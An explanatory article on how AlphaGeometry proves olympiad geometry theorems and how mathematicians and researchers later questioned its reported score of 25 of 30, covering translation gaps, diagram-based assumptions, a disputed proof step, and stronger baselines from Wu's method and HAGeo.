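# How mathematicians and AI researchers assessed AlphaGeometry

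## How AlphaGeometry works and what its authors reported

AlphaGeometry is a computer program that proves theorems of plane geometry. In January 2024, Trinh, Wu and colleagues reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, published in *Nature*, that it had solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO). The best earlier program had solved ten. The IMO is a yearly contest in which high-school students face six problems worth seven points each, and two of the six are usually geometry. Mathematicians and other AI researchers then read the program's proofs, ran older methods on the same 30 problems and argued over how much the score of 25 meant.

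AlphaGeometry began as Trieu Trinh's doctoral project at New York University, where He He was the adviser, according to a short NYU news notice, *AlphaGeometry*. Trinh was a resident at Google from 2021 to 2023, and three of the five authors (Yuhuai Wu, Quoc Le and Thang Luong) joined the work through Google. On the day of publication, the mathematician van Doorn (2024) opened a discussion titled *AlphaGeometry* on the chat server for Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Trinh joined the next day, and several details below about how the test set was assembled come from Trinh's posts there.

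### The deduction engine and the language model

Some geometry provers give every point coordinates, turn the theorem into polynomial equations and do algebra until an answer comes out. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, works this way. It can settle whether a theorem is true, but it leaves no argument that a person could follow. AlphaGeometry looks instead for a synthetic proof, meaning one that goes from geometric fact to geometric fact without coordinates, as a student's proof would. (The word has a different sense in "synthetic data", which are training examples that a program generates.)

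A deduction engine called DD+AR carries out most of the steps in a proof. DD stands for deductive database, a method that Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang published in 2000. It uses a list of rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". One of AlphaGeometry's rules is that if E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC. The engine applies each rule wherever it fits, adds the results to the known facts and repeats the process.

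Trinh and colleagues added algebraic reasoning (AR). Olympiad proofs are full of what contestants call angle chasing, in which they work out angles from equalities and differences between other angles. A fixed list of if-then rules handles this poorly. AR writes every known equality as a linear equation. It expresses an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, each measured from the horizontal, and a ratio as a difference of logarithms, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine then solves the whole system by Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for simultaneous linear equations, to find new equalities. For example, a − b = b − c gives a + c = 2b, and d − c = a − d gives a + c = 2d. Both equations are needed to conclude that b = d.

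DD and AR pass new facts back and forth until neither can derive any more. This takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

DD+AR alone cannot solve many Olympiad problems, because their proofs need an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention. DD+AR never adds anything to the figure, and a program could not try every addition because there are infinitely many possible points. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained a language model, a type of neural network, to write out one promising construction at a time.

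They illustrate the procedure with the old theorem that if AB = AC in a triangle ABC, the angles at B and C are equal. A person must first translate the problem into the program's restricted language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the successor system, writes the goal as "eqangle b a b c c b c a", which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. DD+AR runs and exhausts its rules without reaching the goal. The language model then takes the problem as text and proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine runs again on the enlarged figure. Now BD = DC because D is the midpoint, AB = AC by assumption, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so their corresponding angles are equal. Since D lies on BC, the angles at B and C in these triangles are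 those of the original triangle, which completes the proof. If the engine had failed again, the language model would have proposed another point to add to the figure that already included D.

In practice, the search follows many such attempts in parallel. At each step, the model writes 32 candidate constructions and the program keeps the 512 attempts that the model scores highest, for up to 16 rounds. Trinh and colleagues used four graphics processors for the language model and a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors, shared across all thirty problems, for the engine. On Problem 3 of the 2015 Olympiad, the search added three points and produced a 109-step proof. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), includes a condensed version. After each success, the program reruns the engine with different subsets of the added points removed to find out which ones the proof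 doesn't need.

The language model's contribution to a finished proof is therefore the added points and nothing else. Every deduction in it comes from DD+AR.

### Training data

The language model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, but a small one, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It had to learn from examples which constructions help. Very few geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues used a program to generate the examples.

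The program first builds a random figure, one object at a time, by steps such as taking a midpoint or the centre of a circle. The authors sampled nearly 1 billion of these figures. DD+AR then deduces everything it can about each one. For every fact it deduces, a traceback procedure works backwards to find the smallest set of starting assumptions that the fact depends on. Those assumptions, the fact and the steps between them make up a theorem with its proof.

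At this point no theorem has an auxiliary construction, because every point in the proof was in the figure from the start. The program creates constructions by moving points from the problem statement into the proof. In the authors' example, the engine has proved that a line HA is perpendicular to BC, using two more points, D and E. HA and BC can be drawn without D or E, so the program moves those two points into the proof as constructions. The problem, which routine deduction could solve before, now requires the solver to come up with D and E. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* explains the same step plainly for general readers.

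The procedure ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced roughly 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million unique theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which had at least one auxiliary construction. Most of the proofs were short, and only about 0.05% were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the Olympiad problems. The most complex had 247 steps.

The authors trained the model in two phases, first on all 100 million proofs, the great majority of them pure deduction, and then on the 9 million with constructions. The system solved 25 problems with both phases, 21 without the first, and 23 without the second. The first phase helped even though the model doesn't have to deduce anything during a search. The authors reason that a good construction depends on what the engine can deduce from it, so a model trained on the engine's deductions suggests better points.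 The system also solved 21 problems when they trained the model on a fifth of the data.

None of the thirty test problems appeared among the 100 million theorems. People wrote the rules of the deductive database and the list of steps for building figures, but the language model did not learn from any human-written proofs or problems.

### How the authors made IMO-AG-30

Benchmarks of Olympiad mathematics at the time left out geometry because stating its problems in a general-purpose proof language such as Lean took a lot of preparatory work. Trinh and colleagues avoided that work by adopting a narrower language from earlier geometry software, mainly JGEX (Java Geometry Expert). Chervonyi and colleagues list the nine kinds of statement the language allowed in AlphaGeometry: that two segments, two angles or two ratios are equal, that two lines are parallel or perpendicular, that three points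 lie on a line or four on a circle, and that an angle has a given size or a ratio a given value.

Nothing in that list can express "less than", so AlphaGeometry could not handle geometric inequalities. It also could not handle combinatorial geometry, which deals with counting and arranging geometric objects. The authors could express 75% of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry problems since 2000. These became the test set IMO-AG-30, which has thirty entries from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2022. Some later papers, such as *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), call it IMO-30.

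Trinh collected the problems and translated them by hand, as he explained in the discussion van Doorn had started. Some entries are only part of an Olympiad problem. Problem 2 of 2002 asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, the point where its three angle bisectors meet. Trinh split it into two entries, each asking for a proof that the point lies on one of the bisectors. Translation could also make a problem less strict. Problem 1 of 2004 asked contestants to prove that a point P lies between B and C, but the translated version asks only for a proof that P lies on the line BC, because "between" expresses an inequality.

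### The published results

Trinh and colleagues compared ten solvers on the thirty entries. Four of the results matter most for the later debate.

| Method | Entries solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method | 10 |
| DD+AR | 14 |
| DD+AR with human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

For Wu's method, the authors used an existing implementation and counted any problem it decided within 48 hours. The heuristics in the third row are fixed recipes for adding points, which Chou and co-workers wrote for earlier software. One of the 18 recipes applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and it extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. Duan and colleagues give another example of a fixed rule, in which the program adds the midpoint of AD when the midpoints of AB and CD are present. The authors gave the solver in the third row 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half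 per problem, to match AlphaGeometry's computing power.

The deductive database (DD) alone solved seven problems. Adding algebraic reasoning (AR) raised the total to 14, and adding the language model's constructions raised it to 25. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, solved none when asked to write whole proofs in English. When GPT-4 replaced AlphaGeometry's language model as the source of constructions for DD+AR, the system solved 15, one more than DD+AR alone.

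The researchers also tested the systems on a larger set of 231 problems from textbooks, regional contests and famous theorems. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences were smaller on these mostly easier problems: AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, the engine with human-designed heuristics 92.2% and Wu's method 75%.

To compare these results with human ones, Trinh and colleagues had to convert the contestants' marks, because an IMO contestant can earn from 0 to 7 points on a problem, whereas a program either proves the theorem or does not. They divided each human score by seven, so that 4 points counts as 0.57 of a problem solved, and added up the fractions over the test set. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the averages as 15.2 for all contestants, 19.3 for bronze medallists, 22.9 for silver and 25.9 for gold. The gold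 medallists' figure corresponds to an average mark of about six out of seven per problem, and the lost points may be spread across many problems rather than concentrated in four unsolved ones.

The comparison is approximate, according to the *Nature* paper. Contestants read the problems in ordinary language, while the program received translations into a formal language. The contest also covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics.

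With that caveat, the authors wrote that AlphaGeometry was "approaching the performance of an average International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gold medallist". It solved 25 problems, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist. Trinh and Luong added that it had solved the 25 within the contest's time limit; in the paper, the authors had calculated how much parallel hardware each problem would need to finish in time. They also reported that the program solved both geometry problems in 2000 and in 2015, and that two perfect scores, worth 14 points out of 42, were enough for a bronze medal in those years. For this they relied on Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team, who graded the solutions and recommended full marks.

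The authors also described AlphaGeometry's proofs as readable by humans, in contrast to the output of Wu's method, because the proofs are synthetic and a simple template turns each step into an English sentence. The program records which assumptions each step depends on, and this record led to what the authors presented as a small discovery. The translated version of Problem 1 of 2004 assumes that a point O is the midpoint of BC, but the program's proof never uses this assumption, so the translated theorem also holds for other positions of O on line BC.

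The authors hoped to extend their method, which the paper's title describes as working "without human demonstrations", beyond geometry. They argued that the same procedure could supply training data in any branch of mathematics that has a formal description of its objects, a way to sample random assumptions, a deduction engine and a traceback procedure for that engine. They did not expect this to be easy in every branch, and noted that the formal descriptions in combinatorics were still at an early stage.

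## What experts found when they read the proofs

The bronze-medal comparison depended on one reader, the United States coach Evan Chen, who recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to the geometry problems of 2000 and 2015. *imo_ag_30*, an annotated list of the test set by the Huawei research centre LMCRC, has two problems for each of those years, so Chen's grading covered four of the 25 solved entries. Trinh and colleagues report that two of the four, Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 3 of 2015, are among the three solved problems on which human contestants scored lowest, and those three also took the program's longest proofs.

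In Google DeepMind's announcement, Chen called AlphaGeometry's output "both verifiable and clean". He said that earlier AI solutions to proof problems were right only some of the time, so a person had to check them, whereas AlphaGeometry's had a structure that a machine could check. He added that a brute-force program using coordinates might have produced "pages and pages of tedious algebra calculation". AlphaGeometry instead used the rules about angles and similar triangles that students use.

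A proof that is readable by that standard can still be hard to follow. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that the program works with "a much lower-level toolkit for proving than humans do", and that this limits how readable its proofs are. A contestant can switch to complex numbers when the geometry gets awkward. AlphaGeometry's language cannot express such an argument, so the program has to prove the result through long chains of small equalities, as in its 109-step proof of Problem 3 of 2015.

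In *AlphaGeometry2*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2025) thought the work on the successor system very impressive overall, but they described its proofs as written in a stylised, "hard-to-read" notation, unlike anything a human mathematician would write. This is consistent with Chen's praise, because Chen was comparing the 2024 proofs with coordinate algebra, while Davis and Marcus were comparing the 2025 proofs with a mathematician's prose. A template had also turned the 2024 proofs into English sentences.

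Joseph Myers, who writes Olympiad geometry in Lean, noticed that the English text for one entry defined two different points as the circumcentre of the same triangle, which would make them the same point. He could not see the error in the underlying formal file. Trinh confirmed in the discussion that the program that produced the English document had introduced errors.

### Macbeth's recount

Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who had seen the paper shortly before publication, was more interested in whether the program had proved what the Olympiad problems required. On the day the paper came out, she wrote in the Lean discussion that she would call the score "more like 21/32".

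She objected to four of the solved entries. Problem 4 of 2003 and Problem 5 of 2004 are "if and only if" problems, in which a contestant must show that each of two conditions implies the other, but the translations keep only one direction. Problem 5 of 2005 asks for a proof that a point with a certain property exists. Finding the point is part of the contestant's work, but the translation gives the program the point. Problem 1 of 2008 has two components. AlphaGeometry solved one, and the authors counted it as a full problem.

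Macbeth also listed five problems that were missing from the test set but that she thought the language could probably express: Problem 1 of 2005, Problem 2 of 2007, Problem 3 of 2013, Problem 3 of 2014 and Problem 6 of 2018. LMCRC agrees about the first three and suggests that they may be overdetermined, meaning that they place more conditions on some point than are needed to fix its position. The part of the program that builds the figure handles such problems badly, which would explain their absence.

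Macbeth's numerator is easy to reproduce, since 25 less 4 is 21, but her denominator of 32 is harder. The thirty entries come from 28 Olympiad problems, because Trinh split Problem 2 of 2002 and Problem 1 of 2008 into two entries each. Adding her five gives 33, one more than her total. If the two halves of the 2002 problem also count once in the numerator, the result is 20 out of 33, or 61%, compared with 66% by her count and 83% as published. Her wording, "more like 21/32", suggests a rough count, and the exact denominator matters little to her point.

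How much the translations matter depends on how the score is used. In a comparison between programs, a dropped direction or a named point helps every program alike, because all of them received the same translations, as Trinh argued in the thread about the paper's comparisons with other solvers. The contestants, however, earned their marks on the original problems. Macbeth still found the result impressive, but described it in much more modest terms than a comparison with gold medallists, saying that AlphaGeometry would generally solve the easier geometry problem on an IMO paper, the one set as Problem 1 or Problem 4.

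### The missing angle condition in IMO 2002 Problem 2

Myers objected to Problem 2 of 2002 the next day, though Macbeth had not. His example shows how a translation can lose marks without looking wrong.

The problem begins with a circle with centre O and diameter BC, and a point A on the circle such that angle AOB is less than 120 degrees. The perpendicular bisector of OA cuts the circle at E and F. Contestants must prove that a certain point J on line AC is the incentre of triangle CEF.

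Some angle chasing shows that J is one radius away from A, in the direction of C. If the radius is r, then AC = 2r cos(½∠AOB), which is greater than r exactly when the angle AOB is less than 120 degrees. In that case J lies between A and C and is the incentre of the triangle. If the angle is larger, J lies beyond C, outside the triangle, and is an excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side from the outside and the extensions of the other two.

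AlphaGeometry's language cannot express the condition, because it is an inequality. The language also cannot easily distinguish an incentre from an excentre, because it measures angles between whole lines. By this measure, the line that bisects the angle inside the triangle at a corner and the line that bisects the angle outside it each make equal angles with the two sides. In *Newclid*, which describes a rewritten version of AlphaGeometry's engine, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) explain that the definitions of incentre and excentre give the engine equivalent symbolic facts and differ only in the coordinates the program assigns to the point.

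Myers found nothing in AlphaGeometry's solutions that made up for the missing condition. He wrote that contestants at the 2002 Olympiad who failed to use the condition to rule out the excentre got at most 6 of the 7 points, so AlphaGeometry should not claim more. Van Doorn went further, concluding that the program's logic seemed unsound and that this proof contained a mistake about the configuration.

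Trinh's reply answers van Doorn better than it answers Myers. Trinh wrote in the discussion that the rules cannot express inequalities, and that the translated problem is therefore to prove that the point is either the incentre or an excentre. On that reading, the program proved a weaker statement rather than a false one, and the fault lies in the translation. But a contestant who proved the weaker statement would still lose a mark. Under the scaling that the authors applied to humans, the remaining 6 points would count as 0.86 of a problem, while AlphaGeometry received credit for two whole entries.

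Trinh accepted that the comparison with humans was imperfect and added that a truly fair one would have to follow the convention of the AIMO, a prize competition for AI systems in Olympiad mathematics. Myers suggested adding a term for "incentre or excentre" to the language, so that a single entry could represent the problem, and including notes with benchmarks of this kind on what each translation had changed. He had written such notes for his own Lean version of Problem 2 of 2019, which had required 200 contributions to Lean's mathematical library before he could state and prove it properly.

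### Facts that the engine reads off a diagram

Van Doorn's worry about soundness outlasted the 2002 problem. A proof system is sound if it can prove only true statements. Many geometric rules are true only under a non-degeneracy condition, such as that two points differ or that two lines are not parallel. When Myers wrote his Olympiad proof in Lean, most of the work was proving such conditions. He could find no proofs of them in AlphaGeometry's printed output and did not know how the program worked without them.

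Julien Narboux, a computer scientist who works on geometry proofs, pointed to the midpoint rule, which states that if E and F are the midpoints of AB and AC, then line EF is parallel to BC. The rule should also require B and C to be different points. If they coincide, so do E and F, and neither pair defines a line. One might assume that the points given in a problem are in general position, but Narboux argued that when a proof adds new points, it should show that they are not degenerate either, which can force the proof to split into cases. He asked Trinh how the program dealt with this, but Trinh did not address the question in the thread.

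Mirek Olšák wrote GeoLogic, an earlier geometry program whose algebraic procedure was extended for AlphaGeometry, and later became a co-author of the AlphaGeometry2 paper. To his knowledge, AlphaGeometry relied on a numerical model in the same way as GeoLogic. The program computes coordinates for one figure that satisfies the assumptions, and when a rule depends on how the points are arranged, it checks the arrangement using those coordinates. Duan and colleagues give the example of checking that three points do not lie on one line. They also note that the engine treats all points as distinct. In the midpoint rule, therefore, the program assumes that B and C differ, and no line of the proof establishes it.

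How much this matters depends on the kind of fact. One drawing is usually good evidence that two points are distinct. If the assumptions forced the points to coincide, they would do so in every drawing, and if they coincide only in special cases, a program that picks positions at random will almost never draw one. The drawing can't rule out those special cases, though, and a complete proof may have to deal with them. A drawing is much weaker evidence about order and orientation, such as whether a point lies between two others or which side of a line it is on, because these can change from one ordinary figure to the next.

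Sicca and colleagues found a case of the more serious kind in the published proof of Problem 2 of 2009, whose correctness "depends on a choice made at random by the software". Myers quoted this verdict in Lean users' later discussion *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025). Their rewritten engine lets the user fix the random seed, so that the software at least makes the same choices each time. Sicca and colleagues also discovered that AlphaGeometry uses some rules that are hard-coded in the program and missing from its published rule file, so a reader can't check the system by checking that file.

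Not every accusation in the 2025 discussion held up. The person who started it had also called one of AlphaGeometry's basic rules wrong. Under this rule, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, angles APB and AQB are equal. With ordinary angles, this fails when P and Q are on opposite sides of AB, since the two angles then add up to 180 degrees. But AlphaGeometry uses directed angles between lines and ignores differences of 180 degrees, so the rule covers both cases. The poster withdrew the objection two days later but kept the one about orientation, which had turned out to be the hardest part of translating the engine's proofs into Lean.

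Trinh and colleagues had been fairly open about this. They describe their language as coming with "human-like non-degeneracy and topological assumptions" and each proof step as "logically and numerically verified". The comparison with humans is partly fair. Myers wrote that contestants also skip most of these conditions because they are obvious from the figure. But contestants sometimes have to prove them. In Problem 6 of 2023, a contestant could lose points for not showing that six particular points do not all lie on one circle.

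### The disputed step in IMO 2020 Problem 1

Duan and colleagues reported in December 2025 that one of the 25 proofs, the one for Problem 1 of 2020, is wrong at step 9. They kept the finding in the version they published in July 2026.

The step takes as given that P, A and M lie on a line, as do A, Z and D, and A, D and E. It also uses the equalities ∠OPM = ∠ONM and ∠ODE = ∠ONE. Its conclusion is that the angle between PO and AM equals the angle between DO and AZ.

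Since PM and AM are the same line, the first pair makes the angle between PO and AM equal to the angle between NO and NM. Similarly, DE and AZ are the same line, so the second pair makes the angle between DO and AZ equal to the angle between NO and NE. The conclusion therefore follows only if NM and NE are the same line, which means M, N and E must be collinear. Step 9 does not list this collinearity as a premise, and Duan and colleagues state that it is "not proven".

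The printed argument has a real gap, but "wrong" may not be the right word for it, because the published evidence doesn't settle whether M, N and E are collinear. Duan and colleagues do not say that the points fail to be collinear, and they do not report measuring them in a drawing, which would be a quick test. The engine may also have derived the collinearity without printing it. According to Trinh and colleagues, the program stores facts about collinear points in a graph that has some of the rules built into it, and it spells out the deductions made by those rules only when it converts a finished proof into text. An error in that conversion would produce this kind of gap.

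Duan and colleagues lowered AlphaGeometry's score from 25 to 24 because of the error in its proof of Problem 1 of 2020. They suspected a programming mistake and concluded that people should check such proofs by hand. For their own solver, HAGeo, which has no neural network, they had an IMO gold medallist check the proofs on the same test set. That was a sensible precaution and a wider one than the 2024 authors took, since the faulty proof was not among the four that Chen graded.

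*Nature* has published a correction to the AlphaGeometry paper. *Author Correction* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), dated 23 February, changed the spelling of one name in the acknowledgements, from P. Pak to P. Bak. Trinh had written in January that he was revising the supplementary document in response to the comments in the Lean discussion, but the correction does not mention that document or address the experts' findings.

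### Readable, checked and complete

"Human-readable", "verified" and "full marks" describe different things about a proof. A proof is readable if a person can follow its steps, which is what Chen praised. It has passed the program's own check if the engine accepted every step, using its built-in rules and the coordinates of its drawing. A check in Lean would also require someone to prove each non-degeneracy condition or include it in the problem statement. A proof is a full Olympiad answer only if it proves the original problem, including any case the graders want to see.

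The solution to Problem 2 of 2002 has the first two properties and falls one point short of the third. Nobody has published marks for most of the other solved entries, and outsiders would find it hard to assign them without the official mark schemes. Myers had suggested to the AIMO organisers that they ask the IMO Board to publish those schemes. The schemes would show, for each problem, whether contestants had to prove a particular fact about the configuration to get all seven points.

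## How many of the problems older and simpler methods solve

The flawed translations in IMO-AG-30 matter less in a comparison between programs, but the results still depend on how well the experimenters ran each program. Trinh and colleagues reported solving 10 problems with Wu's method and 18 with their own engine and human-designed heuristics. Other groups have since solved 15 with Wu's method and 28 with a solver that adds points by rule and uses no neural network.

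### Wu's method on a parallelogram

A small theorem is enough to show how Wu's method turns geometry into algebra: the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other.

Put the corner A at (0, 0), B at (u₁, 0) and D at (u₂, u₃). For ABCD to be a parallelogram, C must then be (u₁ + u₂, u₃). The u's can take any value. The diagonals AC and BD cross at a point E = (x₁, x₂), whose coordinates depend on the u's through two equations:

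- E lies on AC: x₂(u₁ + u₂) − x₁u₃ = 0
- E lies on BD: x₂(u₂ − u₁) − (x₁ − u₁)u₃ = 0

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one removes x₁ and leaves u₁(2x₂ − u₃) = 0. If u₁ is not zero, then x₂ = u₃/2. Putting that value into the equation for AC gives x₁u₃ = u₃(u₁ + u₂)/2, so x₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/2 if u₃ is not zero. The point with these coordinates is the midpoint of both AC and BD, which proves the theorem.

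The general procedure works the same way. It rearranges the hypotheses so that each equation brings in one new dependent coordinate, here x₂ and then x₁. It then divides the conclusion by these equations in turn. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, except perhaps where a quantity the procedure assumed to be non-zero is zero.

In the example those quantities are u₁ and u₃, and the algebra produced both conditions without anyone having to think of them. If u₁ = 0, A and B are the same point. If u₃ = 0, all four corners lie on one line. Either way AC and BD are the same line, E can be anywhere on it, and the theorem fails. AlphaGeometry checks non-degeneracy conditions like these against a drawing or assumes them, whereas Wu's method prints them as part of the result. Kovács and Vujic (2024), in *Open Source Prover in the Attic*, a paper on the geometry program JGEX, note that in many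 cases the conditions the method prints are necessary for the theorem to hold.

The method does not produce an argument that a geometry student would recognise. A textbook would prove the theorem with a pair of congruent triangles, but no triangle appears in the calculation above. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012) describes a prover that reports the translation into algebra, whether it proved the theorem, the time and memory used, and the non-degeneracy conditions translated back into geometric language.

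### Fifteen problems instead of ten

In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues reran Wu's method on IMO-AG-30. They translated the problems into JGEX by hand and, for several of them, checked that the equations JGEX generated were correct. JGEX had no suitable constructions for four of the 30 problems, so they could run the method on only 26.

It solved 15 of them on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen took less than five seconds each, and Problem 4 of 2015 took three minutes. On the problems it did not solve, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

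AlphaGeometry had failed on two of the 15, Problem 3 of 2021 and the second half of Problem 1 of 2008. Together, the two programs therefore solve 27 entries, more than the gold medallists' average of 25.9. Macbeth had objected to AlphaGeometry receiving full credit for the 2008 problem without solving its second half.

Sinha and colleagues also ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, DD+AR, stopping when either succeeded. DD+AR solves 14 problems, Wu's method solves 15 and both solve 8, so together they solve 14 + 15 − 8 = 21. That is between the average scores of bronze (19.3) and silver (22.9) medallists and slightly nearer to bronze, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result when it says the combination can "rival silver medalists".

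The paper calls the combination a "classic method", which is only partly accurate. DD+AR has no neural network, but Trinh and colleagues introduced it in the AlphaGeometry paper and listed it among their contributions. Wu's method paired with the older deductive database, which solved seven problems alone, would solve between 15 and 21. The score of 21 is a fair baseline for judging what the language model added, but it is too high as a measure of what geometry software could do before AlphaGeometry.

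Neither paper explains why Trinh and colleagues solved only ten problems with Wu's method. Time cannot be the reason, because they allowed 48 hours per problem, and the software is unlikely to be, since they cite JGEX as the implementation. That leaves how each team set up the problems, which is a plausible explanation that nobody has confirmed. According to *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the efficiency of algebraic methods is sensitive to the choice of coordinates, the formulation of the problem and the order of the variables. In the parallelogram, putting A at the origin and B on the horizontal axis leaves three free quantities, while a careless placement would leave six. In an Olympiad figure with a dozen points, a choice like that could decide whether the computation fits in memory.

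Trinh and colleagues reported that Gröbner bases, the other main algebraic method, solved four of 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues cited a master's thesis in which Peter Novotný used them to prove 11 of the 17 IMO geometry problems from 1984 to 2003, after adding non-degeneracy conditions by hand. The problem sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they again suggest that an algebraic method's score depends heavily on who prepares the input. In a later workshop version of their paper, *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues complained that implementations of the classical methods are scarce, slow and limited in the constructions they accept. They thought better ones might overtake AlphaGeometry without machine learning.

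### Whether algebraic methods are relevant

Trinh and colleagues wrote that they did not dwell on Wu's method because computer algebra is "not of interest to AI research". They said AI researchers prefer search because it is "a more human-like and general-purpose process". They granted that algebraic methods are stronger in theory and described that branch as largely solved. Zhang, Song and colleagues, who built a rival system called TongGeometry, raise two other objections in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024). They argue that human readers get little from a purely algebraic proof and that the method uses too much time and memory to be practical.

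Sinha and colleagues replied that resembling human reasoning and being general are separate virtues. Wu's method does not resemble human reasoning, but it applies to any theorem whose hypotheses and conclusion are algebraic equations, including theorems of solid geometry that synthetic provers can prove only with great difficulty. The researchers also answered part of the practical objection with their timings, at least for the 15 problems the method solved.

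The reply is right about generality, although the two sides use the word differently. Wu's method covers more geometry than AlphaGeometry, while Trinh and colleagues hoped that their way of producing training data, rather than the finished prover, would be general. The difference in how humanlike the methods are is less clear than either side suggests, because human contestants also calculate with coordinates, which they call "bashing".

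The AlphaGeometry paper used Wu's method as its baseline. Its abstract compares AlphaGeometry's score of 25 with "the previous best method that only solves ten problems". Wu's method can solve 15, which matters to that comparison whether or not AI researchers find it interesting.

Shen and colleagues' system uses a language model to plan a proof and break it into smaller claims, then converts only selected claims into polynomials. Converting a whole figure at once can produce very large polynomial systems, and Sinha's laptop ran out of memory on problems handled this way. For each algebraic claim, a computer algebra program looks for a certificate, which writes the desired polynomial as a sum of multiples of the hypotheses. In the parallelogram example, u₁(2x₂ − u₃) is the left side of the equation for AC minus the left side of the equation for BD. Finding a certificate can be hard, but checking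 one only requires multiplying it out, which the proof language Lean does.

The system translated 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean and proved 29 of them as translated. It found counterexamples to the other 14 translations, which showed that they were faulty, and it proved all 14 problems after experts corrected the statements.

### HAGeo adds points without a neural network

In December 2025, Duan and colleagues beat AlphaGeometry's score without machine learning, though not with algebra. Their solver, HAGeo, keeps AlphaGeometry's overall design but replaces the language model with a short list of rules and a random choice.

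Trinh and colleagues had tested fixed recipes that add points based on what the problem states. HAGeo instead computes coordinates for the figure and looks for coincidences. Three lines seldom pass through one point by accident, so a point where three meet is probably worth adding. The same goes for a midpoint or reflection that happens to fall on another line or a circle, and for the foot of a perpendicular that happens to fall on another line. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC whose altitudes meet at H. The midpoint of AH falls on the circle through the midpoints of the three sides, so HAGeo would list it as a candidate.

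In each attempt, the program lists the candidates and picks from them at random for six rounds, then runs the engine on the enlarged figure. Some candidates are purely random constructions, included for variety. Duan and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 attempts on each of the 30 Olympiad problems, using a 64-core machine with no graphics processor.

Duan and colleagues' engine solved 15 problems with no added points, and HAGeo solved 28. Surprisingly, a control that ignored the rules and added points at random solved 25 according to the December preprint, or 24 according to the version published in July 2026. Both figures are close to the 24 that they credit to AlphaGeometry.

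They also argued that the 30 entries were too few and mostly too easy, and they assembled a harder set, HAGeo-409. It has 409 competition problems rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty, and each rating is the average of votes by users of a Chinese platform for Olympiad problems. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. The table shows how many problems each method solved. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts per problem.

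| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

With 8,192 attempts, random points solved 218 and HAGeo 287.

The last two columns come from the same engine with the same number of attempts, so the difference between them shows how much choosing points well helps. On the 136 problems rated 4 or higher, HAGeo solved 35 and random points solved 15. Guidance clearly helps, and helps more on hard problems, even though HAGeo's guidance did not come from training. AlphaGeometry also solved 15 of those 136, so random points did better than it only on the easier problems.

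### What the language model contributed

HAGeo shows that a program can now reach AlphaGeometry's score without a language model. The two systems differ in much more than how they choose points, so this result doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's language model contributed nothing in 2024.

HAGeo's engine took 1.75 seconds on average on the Olympiad entries, while AlphaGeometry's took 42.77 seconds. Duan and colleagues stopped every engine run after 60 seconds. That limit would hardly affect their own engine but leaves AlphaGeometry's little spare time, especially once extra points enlarge the figure. Their engine can also reason about one point that a problem defines in two different ways, while AlphaGeometry's treats all points as distinct.

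AlphaGeometry also ran with a much smaller search on HAGeo-409 than in *Nature*. To fit their machine and time limit, Duan and colleagues kept 16 attempts at each step instead of 512, for 8 rounds instead of 16. The effect may be moderate, since keeping only 8 attempts in the *Nature* tests lowered the score from 25 to 21. If the smaller search lowered the HAGeo-409 score by the same proportion, the full search would have solved about 210 problems instead of 177, level with random points and still well behind HAGeo. This estimate is rough because harder problems may well depend more on a large search. The score of 24 on the Olympiad entries is unaffected by the smaller search because it is the published result minus one proof.

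Thirty problems are also too few to separate systems with close scores. If the 30 are treated as a sample from a larger pool, chance alone would move a score of 25 by about two in either direction, so the lead of 28 over 24 or 25 is weak evidence by itself. The gap of 86 problems on HAGeo-409 is much too large to be chance, so it must come from the engines, the search settings or the choice of points.

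The *Nature* paper better isolates the language model's contribution because it kept the engine, DD+AR, the same. DD+AR solved 25 problems with points chosen by the model, seven more than with points chosen by fixed recipes.

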